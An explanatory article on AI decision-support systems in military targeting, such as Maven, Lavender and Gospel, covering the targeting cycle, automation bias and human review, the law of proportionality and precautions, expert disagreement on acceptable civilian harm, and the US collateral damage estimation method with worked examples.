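# AI Decision Support in Military Targeting: Proportionality, Escalation, Human Review and Audit Trails

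## How AI systems enter a decision to strike

A military AI decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options for a person who decides whether to use force. Armed forces use such software to search drone video and satellite images for vehicles, propose and rank targets, suggest which aircraft or gun should strike, and forecast harm to nearby civilians. The software does not fire weapons. A commander decides whether to strike, at least formally, and much of the dispute about these systems is over how much of that decision the commander really makes after seeing a recommendation.

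Computer aids to military decisions date to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a system that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a formula that always produces the same output for the same input. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. This lets them handle video, speech and free text, but it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues also point out that the word "support" presumes a benefit, when in some settings the software may reduce the person's role.

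The best-documented current example is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the software company Palantir develops. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and US forces have used it in targeting since at least 2019, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The platform gathers drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps on one screen. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let analysts question that material in ordinary English. The first was Anthropic's Claude, but the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026 over limits on its use. In June a Pentagon official declared under oath that a government version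 of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven's work in that year's war with Iran. The filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself, as eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* noted. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

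Israel's armed forces have reportedly used Lavender, which gives individuals a risk score, and Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine facial recognition software, and Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that guide a drone to its target after jamming cuts the operator's link.

### The targeting cycle

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as "the process of selecting and prioritizing targets and matching the appropriate response". The Air Force has since revised the manual and added requirements on civilian harm (*Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter*, 2026), but the older edition still explains the basics clearly. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners have time to include in a plan, while dynamic targeting deals with those that turn up too late. The manual also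 holds that a target matters only so far as it enables the enemy to do something that the commander needs to affect. Finding an object with a detection model therefore does not establish that striking it would serve any purpose.

Armed forces describe the targeting cycle in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and feed back into one another.

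AI has the smallest role in the first phase. Blanchard and Bruun judge its use there to be more aspirational than real, though AI-run wargames may influence the goals that senior staff set.

Most of the work happens in the second phase, which starts with more data than analysts can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite firm, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. The software's first job is therefore fusion, which means putting onto one map the video, radar, intercepted signals and documents that used to sit in separate systems and formats. Its next job is detection, in which computer-vision models search the images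 and draw a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Other tools process audio, and the company Primer markets one that isolates Russian speech in intercepts, translates it and reduces it to bullet points. Wood and colleagues observe that a harmless local expression could cause a poorly trained system of this kind to make an error.

Nomination follows detection. It is the step from identifying a truck to proposing that it go on the target list. When the proposed target is a person, nomination may rest on nothing visible. A system can compare somebody's movements, calls and contacts with those of known suspects and nominate that person because the patterns match. This inference from resemblance is weaker evidence than an image of a tank. Wood and colleagues also have a moral reason for treating nomination separately from intelligence processing. Software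 that sorts intelligence takes over analytical work, while software that nominates targets lets people hand over the choice of who might die. The underlying mistake can be the same in both cases, but a wrong label in a nomination is closer to a strike.

Planners then pair the target with a weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, the user picks a detected target and the software compares the aircraft and other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. A recommendation algorithm can rank them. At least one American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps to choose the munition. Planners would naturally also make a collateral damage estimate at this stage, which forecasts the death, injury and damage a strike will cause to civilians and their property. There is less evidence about AI's role in these estimates. Blanchard and Bruun cite commentators who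 suggest that AI could improve them, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure, but this does not show that it has.

In the third phase, execution, AI helps track the target. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person is at a given place. In Maven, the user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the effects. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Those transfers took time, but presumably some of them also let another person see the case.

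The fourth phase is assessment. Image models can help judge battle damage, and language models can draft reports. The Marines already file their situation reports through a Maven application. Assessment is meant to correct the next round of targeting, so it should be independent of the original nomination. If it starts from the same labels, it can confirm that a building fell without testing whether the building was the right target.

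### Three duties in every attack

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, places three duties on those who plan and decide attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives; civilians may be attacked only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to check that a target is lawful and to choose weapons, timing and methods that limit civilian harm. They must also give warning where circumstances permit and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates.

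The software affects each legal duty differently. A model that labels a bus as a troop carrier puts distinction at risk. A label that was correct last year, on a building that has since changed hands, creates a problem for precautions that better image recognition will not fix. The collateral damage estimate supplies only one side of the proportionality comparison. Just Security stresses that people remain responsible for operations whether or not they use AI, but adds that a faster tempo and more targets can make all three duties harder to meet.

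### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun place such weapons only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, while decision support can run through the whole cycle. People also make decisions about autonomous weapons, but they do so beforehand and in general terms, specifying a type of target, an area and a number of hours. The weapon then chooses the particular target, whereas with decision support a person makes that choice.

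An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something intervenes. When a decision support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if someone believes the output and acts on it. Requiring a person to act makes the system safer only to the extent that the person can notice the mistake and has the power to refuse.

With a human "in the loop", the system cannot carry out an attack until a person approves it. With a human "on the loop", the system proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can override it, so the attack goes ahead if that person does nothing.

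The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which it detects and selects a target but leaves the engagement to the operator, and an auto-fire mode, in which it engages the selected target independently. A setting therefore determines whether the same equipment supports a decision or acts without one from the operator. Suppose that an operator in manual mode has a few seconds for each target, gets no information except what the system presents, and confirms every time. This is nominally decision support with a human in the loop, but the missiles are fired at the same targets as they would be in auto-fire mode. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the classification has to depend on how a system is used, including its configuration, the rules of engagement and the chain of command. That seems right, and it means that a product's name or brochure is not enough to establish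 whether a human controls the strike.

### Speed and judgement

The military argument for these systems starts with speed and volume. On the first day of the war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven and roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. An anonymous US intelligence official credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. CSIS, which assembles these figures, holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement. The figures do not establish this, because they measure throughput and not how many of the targets were correct.

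Supporters also make a humanitarian argument. They say software does not tire after hundreds of hours of drone video, can retrieve a record of a nearby clinic that a hurried planner would miss, and can free analysts from clerical work so that they have time to think. These claims are plausible, but the public evidence on accuracy is patchy. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. By most accounts the system has improved a great deal since, so those figures don't describe its current accuracy. Showing that it now makes fewer errors than analysts would require repeating the comparison with current models, including in bad weather.

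US military leaders respond to concerns about judgement by saying that people keep the final decision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, one commander distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, from AI that controls it. Critics accept the distinction but doubt that it holds under pressure. The way a screen presents options affects which one people choose, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, adds to the system's influence. In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Fecteau, a lieutenant colonel who works with AI, fears that reviewers will increasingly validate a model's logic when they should challenge it. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that the software's ranking may exclude options before a commander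 sees them, in which case even a diligent reviewer would not find them by studying the shortlist.

Sources disagree on whether better software could also fix this. The War on the Rocks essay proposes a second AI that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, and argues that this could improve oversight while still keeping pace. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, is more sceptical. It argues that a principle behind Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a project to link sensors and weapons, rests on a misunderstanding of what safeguards are for. As UK Defence Journal reported, it compares legal and ethical review to friction, because neither can make anything go faster. Both views may have merit. Software can speed up the search for the facts a check requires, but a check must be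 able to stop a strike, and it will add time when it works as intended.

### Two meanings of escalation

The word "escalation" has two senses in this field. Conflict escalation is an increase in the intensity, scope or stakes of a conflict, and is usually a danger. In offices and software firms, escalating a case means passing it to someone more senior, so some designers use the term "ethical escalation flag" for a safeguard that halts a case or sends it to a higher or slower level of human review. A plainer term for this safeguard is "referral flag".

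A War on the Rocks essay describes a hypothetical case in which intelligence has located an enemy commander in a compound. The strike would be lawful, and the estimate of civilian harm is within limits. But the commander is in contact with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire, and his death would almost certainly end those talks. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser addresses whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser addresses whether it should. The prospect of a longer or wider war is an escalation concern and a good reason to refer the decision upward, since the staff who confirmed the target may know nothing about the talks.

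## What the proportionality rule asks of a commander

A commander may lawfully order a strike on a military target knowing that it will probably kill civilians, but the proportionality rule limits how much civilian harm the commander may accept. The standard wording is in Article 51(5)(b) of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I. The rule prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause incidental" civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects or a mix of these, where the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 gives corresponding instructions to the people who plan and decide on attacks. In the law of self-defence, proportionality refers instead to the scale of a state's whole response to an armed attack.

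### The terms of the rule

The rule applies to one attack at a time. The *Joint Symposium* on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, points out that lawyers do not agree on what an "attack" is. Britain and several other states have declared that they consider the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its separate parts, so a raid on six bridges may be a single attack. Even this broader reading does not let a commander weigh the harm from one strike against the value of winning the war.

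Harm is "incidental" when it results from an attack directed at a military objective. An attack aimed at civilians is unlawful whatever it might achieve, so no proportionality assessment is needed.

The word "expected" makes the civilian side of the comparison a forecast, so harm can count without being certain. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt and Schauss criticise treating certainty as a fixed threshold that a fact either reaches or fails to reach. They argue that this neither reflects how armed forces select targets nor serves the balance the law is meant to strike. If a planner sees a one-in-five chance that a family is at home, the planner would be wrong to record zero expected deaths merely because the house is more likely to be empty.

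"Anticipated" makes the military side a forecast too, and a planner who is optimistic about both sides tilts the comparison twice.

On the usual reading, a "concrete and direct" advantage is substantial and fairly close in time, such as destroying a bridge that an enemy column will need tomorrow. This excludes a hope that enemy morale will eventually sag.

Lawyers disagree about whether the safety of the attacker's own troops counts as an advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) devoted a session to the question at an expert meeting on proportionality. In the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how the law applies to cyber operations, most of the experts refused to count the preservation of one's own forces as an advantage in the case they were discussing. They thought it relevant only to deciding which precautions are feasible.

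The treaty sets no number for "excessive" harm, which is judged against the military advantage expected from the strike. Thirty deaths might not be excessive if the strike would stop a major offensive, but a single death could be if the strike would only destroy a broken-down truck.

### Judging the decision by what was known

The leading test for judging a commander's forecast comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), a judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo during the siege and was charged over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. In paragraph 58, the judges ask whether a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the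 reasonable commander standard.

The proportionality rule judges a strike by what the commander expected or could have foreseen when deciding to attack. If a busload of refugees arrives in the last seconds and nobody could have foreseen it, the strike can be lawful even though it kills twenty people. A commander who expected excessive civilian deaths can have acted unlawfully even if the residents happened to be away and nobody died. The outcome still matters as evidence, since an investigator who finds twenty bodies where staff had forecast none will ask why the forecast was wrong.

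"Reasonable use" also means that commanders cannot cite their own carelessness as an excuse. An officer who leaves a report of displaced families unread cannot plead ignorance of them. Decision support systems make this part of the standard harder to apply, because a force's database may list a clinic that is beside the target but missing from the commander's screen. The Galić wording does not settle whether the clinic was then part of the information available to the commander. The answer probably depends on whether the commander had reason and time to ask for more.

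The judges added that some apparently disproportionate attacks may support an inference that civilians were the real target. They also held that the attacker must still follow the rule even if the defender fails to move civilians away from military objectives.

### Why precautions come first

The Galić judgment requires the attacker to verify the target before weighing the expected harm. Article 57 covers the choice of target as well as the choice of weapon, timing and method. When several targets would yield a similar advantage, planners must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

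The *Tallinn Manual* stresses that these duties apply whether or not the expected harm is excessive. A strike can therefore pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful. For example, if a different fuse would save two lives without any military disadvantage, the commander must use it, even though those two deaths would not have been excessive.

The order is also practical, because expected harm depends on the weapon, hour and angle of attack, and planners cannot assess it until they have settled those.

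"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The duty falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to act, according to a Sanremo round table paper published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021). Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level. According to the paper, there is no reason to read the treaty that way, and soldiers carrying out an attack, for example, may have to verify its target if they can. Under Article 58, defenders must also protect civilians under their control against the effects of attacks, as the aid organisation Diakonia explains.

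Even after an attack is approved, Article 57 requires that it be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. Approval rests on the facts at the time, so someone has to keep watching for changes until the weapon can no longer be recalled.

### States outside the treaty, and the criminal threshold

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Additional Protocol I, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. Some of the states whose armed forces rely most on AI in targeting are therefore not parties to the treaty.

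The proportionality rule also binds states that have not joined Additional Protocol I, because customary law applies to states without their signature. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, a chapter of the Red Cross study of customary law, conclude that state practice has made the rule binding custom in both conflicts between states and civil wars. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual has long included a version of it. Warring parties can also adopt the treaty's provisions by agreement. The parties in Bosnia did so on 22 May 1992, so the judges in Galić did not have to decide whether that war was international.

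Breaking the rule is not always a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must prove that the attacker launched the attack intentionally, knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. The Statute adds the words "clearly" and "overall" to the rule, and both help the defendant, because the first keeps close cases out of court and the second allows a broader view of what the attack was for. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the offence covers only international armed conflicts. A prosecutor's decision to drop a case therefore does not show that the strike was lawful.

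### Lives and advantage share no unit

The rule's central comparison has an old problem, which philosophers call incommensurability. Staff can count expected deaths and describe a destroyed headquarters in terms of delayed orders or lost equipment, but no scale converts one into the other. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist at the Hebrew University, told CFHU, the university's Canadian friends' association, that the rule seems to need a coefficient that, multiplied by military value, gives the permitted number of deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said. He and his colleagues had hoped experts could help them find it.

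*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested this with 1,483 participants: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 Americans with no special knowledge. Each read about two planned attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small airbase. The researchers told everyone that there was no less harmful way to gain the advantage, so that participants would not confuse proportionality with necessity.

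Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then chose among four answers. They could allow the attack only if it put no civilian life at risk, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, give the maximum number of deaths they would accept, or say that they had no reasoned answer. To look for bias, the researchers varied the order of the two cases and whether the attack was in the past or the future. They also showed some participants a figure of 30 deaths to see whether their answers would move towards it.

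Academics and officers avoided the two extremes more often than the lay group did, and they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, which suggests they understood the principle. But they disagreed on how to apply it, as the figures for those who named a number show (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*). The "spread" in the table is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the range that contains the middle half of the answers.

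| Group | Headquarters: median deaths allowed | Headquarters: spread | Airbase: median deaths allowed | Airbase: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 450 | 50 | 85 |
| Officers | 50 | 183 | 50 | 80 |
| Lay group | 47.5 | 90 | 40 | 88 |

Both officer medians are 50, but the medians describe the group, whereas the researchers measured sensitivity by comparing each person's two answers. Among academics, even the 40th and 60th percentiles for the headquarters were 100 deaths apart, so a few extreme answers do not explain the disagreement. Combat experience made no real difference among the officers. In both expert groups, Americans allowed more deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreed less with one another. The officers showed no significant bias, but the academics were as easy to sway as the lay group.

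People in the experiment answered alone, from short descriptions, without a legal adviser or a commander's guidance, and they had to give an exact ceiling, which the law does not require. A staff working together might agree more closely, but the gaps are too wide for the format alone to explain.

An earlier experiment suggests that lawyers' political views may be one source of disagreement. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* summarises a 2016 study in which 331 lawyers each assessed one of sixteen versions of a plan for a targeted killing. They judged the plan more favourably when the goal was more important and the harm to rights smaller, which is consistent with the law. But the chance that a lawyer would call a plan proportionate was 90.9 per cent for hawks, 78.1 per cent for centrists and 52.1 per cent for doves. Changing the facts affected all three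 groups' judgments in much the same way. The political finding is a correlation, because the study could not randomly assign lawyers' politics.

One defense of the rule is that people often compare things that share no unit. Judges set prison terms for assault without a formula for converting injuries into months, and a commander has to judge only whether harm is excessive, which does not require an exact ceiling. The experiment partly supports this, since most experts recognized that the permissible number lies between zero and no limit. But the middle half of the academics' answers for the headquarters ranged from 50 to 500 deaths, which leaves a great deal of room for a commander who wants to strike.

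Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, told CFHU that since experts cannot agree on the number, the focus should be on how a force reached its decision and how it investigates the harm afterwards. Outsiders can check these things, but they cannot replace the test itself, because a force can follow a careful procedure and still approve an excessive strike. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, doubts that experts can give practical guidance at all. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person deciding.

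Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision support systems may reduce the proportionality assessment to numerical computation and push aside the legal and ethical reasoning it needs. If experts differ by hundreds of deaths over the same case, there is also no agreed answer against which to test a program's calculation.

### An ammunition store beside a block of flats

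Suppose an enemy brigade keeps artillery shells in a warehouse on the edge of a town, next to an occupied block of flats. The brigade needs the shells for an assault in two days. Planners propose to hit the warehouse with a large guided bomb at two in the morning, when the residents are asleep. Staff expect four civilian deaths, including any from exploding shells. We take that estimate as given.

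The warehouse is a military objective, but the neighbouring flats are not, and their residents remain civilians. The enemy may have broken the law by storing weapons beside homes, but the four lives still count just as much in the proportionality assessment.

The night attack is expected to kill four people, but by mid-morning most residents are at work or school, and the estimate drops to one death. If the shells will still be there and a daylight raid is no harder, the commander must wait. Attacking at night would be unlawful even if four deaths were not excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying the shells, because a feasible precaution would save three people. If trucks are due at four in the morning to take the shells to the guns, waiting would forfeit that advantage, and the commander may weigh the night attack. Waiting would also be the wrong precaution if a street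 market filled the road outside every morning, because a later attack would put more people at risk.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of weapon. Suppose a smaller bomb with a delayed fuse would burst inside the warehouse, destroy the shells just as surely and lower the night-time estimate to one. If the force has one available, it must use it. If the small bomb would probably leave half the shells intact, the choice is harder, because the commander would be giving up part of the advantage to save three lives. The law gives no formula for that choice and leaves it to judgement. A telephone warning is another precaution to consider. Families can leave in twenty minutes, while moving several hundred tons of shells takes much longer, so a warning might reduce the attacker's advantage only slightly unless it alerted air defences.

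If none of these changes is feasible and four deaths are still expected, proportionality depends on the warehouse's military value. If losing the shells would cripple the assault, most reasonable commanders would probably not find four deaths excessive. In the experiment, Statman and colleagues found that three-quarters of the officers who named a figure for the small airbase would have allowed at least 20 deaths. The comparison is rough because that share excludes officers who would have allowed none, and because the target was an airbase rather than an ammunition store.

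If the warehouse holds only a few crates of cartridges for rifles that the brigade no longer uses, four deaths are excessive, perhaps clearly so, and the building is probably not even a military objective. The hard case lies between these two, where the warehouse is one of twenty and its loss would slow the assault by an hour or two. Reasonable commanders could disagree about whether four deaths would then be excessive, and a criminal court would be unlikely to convict either way. The possibility that the strike might shorten the war by weakening the enemy's will would not help justify it, because that advantage is neither concrete nor direct.

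A commander's casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a higher authority must approve a strike. A cut-off of five lets the commander decide on a strike expected to kill four civilians without asking a superior, but raising or lowering the cut-off does not affect whether four deaths are legally excessive.

Finally, suppose the commander approves the night attack, and ten minutes before release a drone shows forty displaced people sheltering on the ground floor of the flats. The estimate rises from four to twenty-five. Anyone who sees this and can halt the attack must do so, at least until someone with authority has weighed the new figure. If the drone instead shows that the trucks came early and the warehouse is empty, there is no military advantage left to weigh and the attack must be cancelled. If the footage reached the headquarters but nobody looked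 at it, the commander could not rely on the old estimate without explaining why nobody had looked.

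## How much of a proportionality assessment can be computed

In a proportionality assessment, staff forecast the civilian harm from a strike and estimate its military advantage, and the commander then judges whether the harm would be excessive. Software can do much of the forecasting, some of the work on military advantage and very little of the final judgement.

Civilian harm is the easiest part of a proportionality assessment to compute because investigators can count the dead after a strike and compare the count with the estimate. If a method keeps erring in the same direction, staff can correct it.

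Military advantage is also partly a forecast. For the ammunition store beside the block of flats, a model might give an 80 per cent chance that the bomb destroys the shells and predict that losing them would delay the enemy's assault by six hours. The expected delay is then 4.8 hours. But the value of that delay depends on the commander's plans. It could save the town if reinforcements are four hours away, but may change nothing if they are a week away.

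The judgement about excess has no such outcome to check. Even if exactly four people die and the assault starts exactly six hours late, those facts do not show whether four deaths were too many. A fully computed assessment would also need the coefficient linking deaths to military value that Sulitzeanu-Kenan and his colleagues failed to find.

### Working out the four deaths

To forecast deaths, staff can list the places a strike may affect, multiply the number of people in each place by the chance that any one of them will die, and add the results:

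expected deaths = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

The night attack on the ammunition store was estimated to kill four people, and waiting until mid-morning cut the estimate to one. The invented figures below produce both estimates. In them, n is the number of people in a place and p is each person's chance of being killed by the bomb or by any shells it sets off.

| Place | Chance of death for each person | People at 2 a.m. | Expected deaths at 2 a.m. | People in mid-morning | Expected deaths in mid-morning |
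|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats facing the warehouse | 30% | 10 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Rest of the block | 2% | 40 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Street outside | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 51 | 4.0 | 13 | 1.0 |

Waiting changes only how many people are in each place. A smaller bomb also brings the night estimate down to one, by changing the chance of death to 7 per cent in the facing flats, 0.5 per cent in the rest of the block and 10 per cent in the street. If a drone then spots forty displaced people on the ground floor, each with a 52.5 per cent chance of dying, they add 21 expected deaths and raise the original estimate to 25.

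The arithmetic for estimating civilian deaths is easy, but good inputs are hard to get. Staff rarely know how many people are asleep in a building, and each person's chance of death depends on the walls, the windows and where the bomb lands. The American method uses standard tables to estimate both numbers.

### The American method, level by level

The US armed forces set out their method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). According to Defense Daily, a classified edition has since replaced this instruction, so some details may have changed. The basic tools appear to remain in use, since a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still lists the casualty worksheet and the tables of weapon effects among its training materials.

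The method has five levels, and most of the work involves drawing circles on a map. Analysts look up a weapon's "collateral effects radius", the distance within which it poses an unacceptable risk to civilians, and measure it from the aimpoint or the edge of the target. The radius covers the weapon's blast or fragments and also allows for inaccuracy, which has two sources that analysts combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

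total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

Suppose 90 per cent of bombs land within 6 metres of their aimpoint, and 90 per cent of the time the target is within 8 metres of its recorded position. The total error is then 10 metres. If anything civilian lies inside the circle, the estimate at that level is "high" and analysts move to the next level, where tighter limits on the weapon usually shrink the circle.

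At Level 1, analysts confirm that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack. They then draw a circle around the target, large enough to cover the effects of almost any conventional weapon in the American arsenal, and look inside it for homes, schools and other civilian objects. They also check whether a strike could release toxic material or cause a flood or an uncontrollable fire. If their imagery is more than 90 days old, they must tell the commander about the added risk. If they find no problem, the collateral damage estimate is low and the commander can use nearly any conventional weapon.

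Level 2 is limited to precision-guided weapons, and analysts use the largest radius in that group. At Level 3, they choose a specific warhead and fuse. Through Level 3, the method allows a less than 10 per cent chance that a person standing in the open in a summer uniform would be seriously wounded.

At Level 4, a bomb must normally burst underground or inside the target building, so that soil or walls absorb the fragments. Analysts assume that nearby civilians are indoors, where the main danger is a collapsing building. They therefore assess how well neighbouring buildings would withstand the blast and apply a 1 per cent threshold for structural damage.

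Only at Level 5 do analysts estimate how many people the strike will kill or injure. They must do so if the earlier levels have not produced a low estimate, and also if civilians use the target building or the enemy is holding human shields there. The formula for each affected building is:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1.0, if any part of the building falls within the inner half of the radius, or 0.25, if only the outer half reaches the building. Analysts calculate separate totals for day, night and special events such as religious holidays, and round each total up.

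Suppose the block of flats has 20,000 square feet of floor space, and a quarter of it is inside the circle. At night the block houses 50 people, or 2.5 per 1,000 square feet. The estimate is 5 × 2.5 × 0.25 = 3.125, which rounds up to four. By mid-morning only 12 people are at home, and the estimate is 0.75, which rounds up to one. These results match the earlier table only because of the figures chosen, since the worksheet counts casualties, which usually include the wounded. If the inner half of the radius just touches the building, the factor rises to 1.0 and the night estimate rises from four to thirteen. A few metres can make this difference, which is one reason the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the result as a precise casualty count.

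The instruction also condenses the method into five questions. The last is whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage and whether the decision must go to a higher command. At Level 5, the instruction restates the legal ban on excessive harm but gives no step for applying it. The worksheet determines only whether a higher command must decide.

### What the estimate leaves out

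The Joint Chiefs call the method conservative, which is fair for its treatment of weapons, because the tables round radii up and, for many guided weapons, use the least accurate guidance system. But other parts of the method make estimates too low.

The American method leaves out cars on the road, people walking down the street and anyone else whose presence analysts cannot reasonably predict, so the person in the street in the table above would not appear on its worksheet. The method also assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not apply to tank guns or to many of the guns and rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target, although the proportionality rule still covers attacks with them.

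The method also excludes secondary explosions, because analysts cannot predict them consistently, and the instruction lists a weapons cache as one example. For the ammunition store, the method would therefore omit what could be the greatest danger to the people next door, and the commander would have to account for that danger by judgement.

Power lines and larger canals count as protected objects, so analysts check whether the weapon would damage them. But the casualty formula has no term for the effects of losing water or electricity. The estimate would not include, for example, two hospital patients who die the day after the bomb cuts the hospital's power.

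The most serious omission may be the chance that the target is not what staff think it is. Analysts must confirm that somebody has identified the target, but they then treat the identification as correct. A footnote in the instruction attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentification. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the warehouse holds 100 sheltering civilians instead of shells, and the bomb would kill them all. This adds five expected deaths, more than the original estimate of four. Legally, such doubt is first a matter of distinction and precautions. It also means that checking the target more carefully may save more lives than improving the model of blast and fragments.

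### What an average hides

A single number can also mislead when a strike might set off stored ammunition. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the shells burn without exploding and one neighbour dies, and a 10 per cent chance that the whole store explodes and kills 31 people. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 4 deaths, but four deaths is not a possible outcome. The most likely outcome is one death, and the worst is almost eight times the average.

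The figures in the table also average four, but if each person's survival is independent of the others', the strike will usually kill between two and six people. The formula gives the correct average in both cases because an average does not depend on whether people die separately or together. But a commander might accept a strike that will probably kill about four people and refuse one with a 10 per cent chance of killing 31. The treaty's phrase "may be expected" does not specify an average, so a useful estimate would also include the range and what could cause the worst outcome. In this case, the commander might look for a weapon less likely to set off the whole store.

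### Casualty cut-off values

Under the 2015 instruction, the president or the defense secretary could set a casualty cut-off in the rules of engagement for an operation. If neither did, the regional commander could. A Level 5 estimate at or below the cut-off was "low". A higher estimate was "high" and needed approval from the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that power.

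The word "low" can therefore cover a large number of deaths. With a cut-off of three, the night estimate for the attack on the ammunition store would exceed the limit but the morning estimate would not, so the worksheet would carry the restriction "Day attack only". With a cut-off of five, the night attack would also be low and the restriction would disappear. The legal duty to wait where feasible would still apply, so a commander should not treat a low result as permission to strike.

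The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the method does not add to or reduce a commander's legal obligations, and that it should not be the sole justification for delaying an attack on a lawful target. Similarly, the French forces' joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes its estimation method as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". A commander can therefore refuse a strike with a low estimate or press for one with a high estimate.

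Dorsey notes that the United States and its allies used cut-off values in the campaign against Islamic State. Some American officers found them too rigid. Lloyd Austin, who ran US Central Command before becoming defense secretary, had a reputation for giving flexibility to field commanders whose strikes would exceed the cut-off, according to Defense Daily. The Pentagon reportedly removed the values from its targeting doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, saw a drawback to doing without them, telling Defense Daily that cut-offs are a "forcing mechanism" that makes officials discuss how many civilian casualties they would accept.

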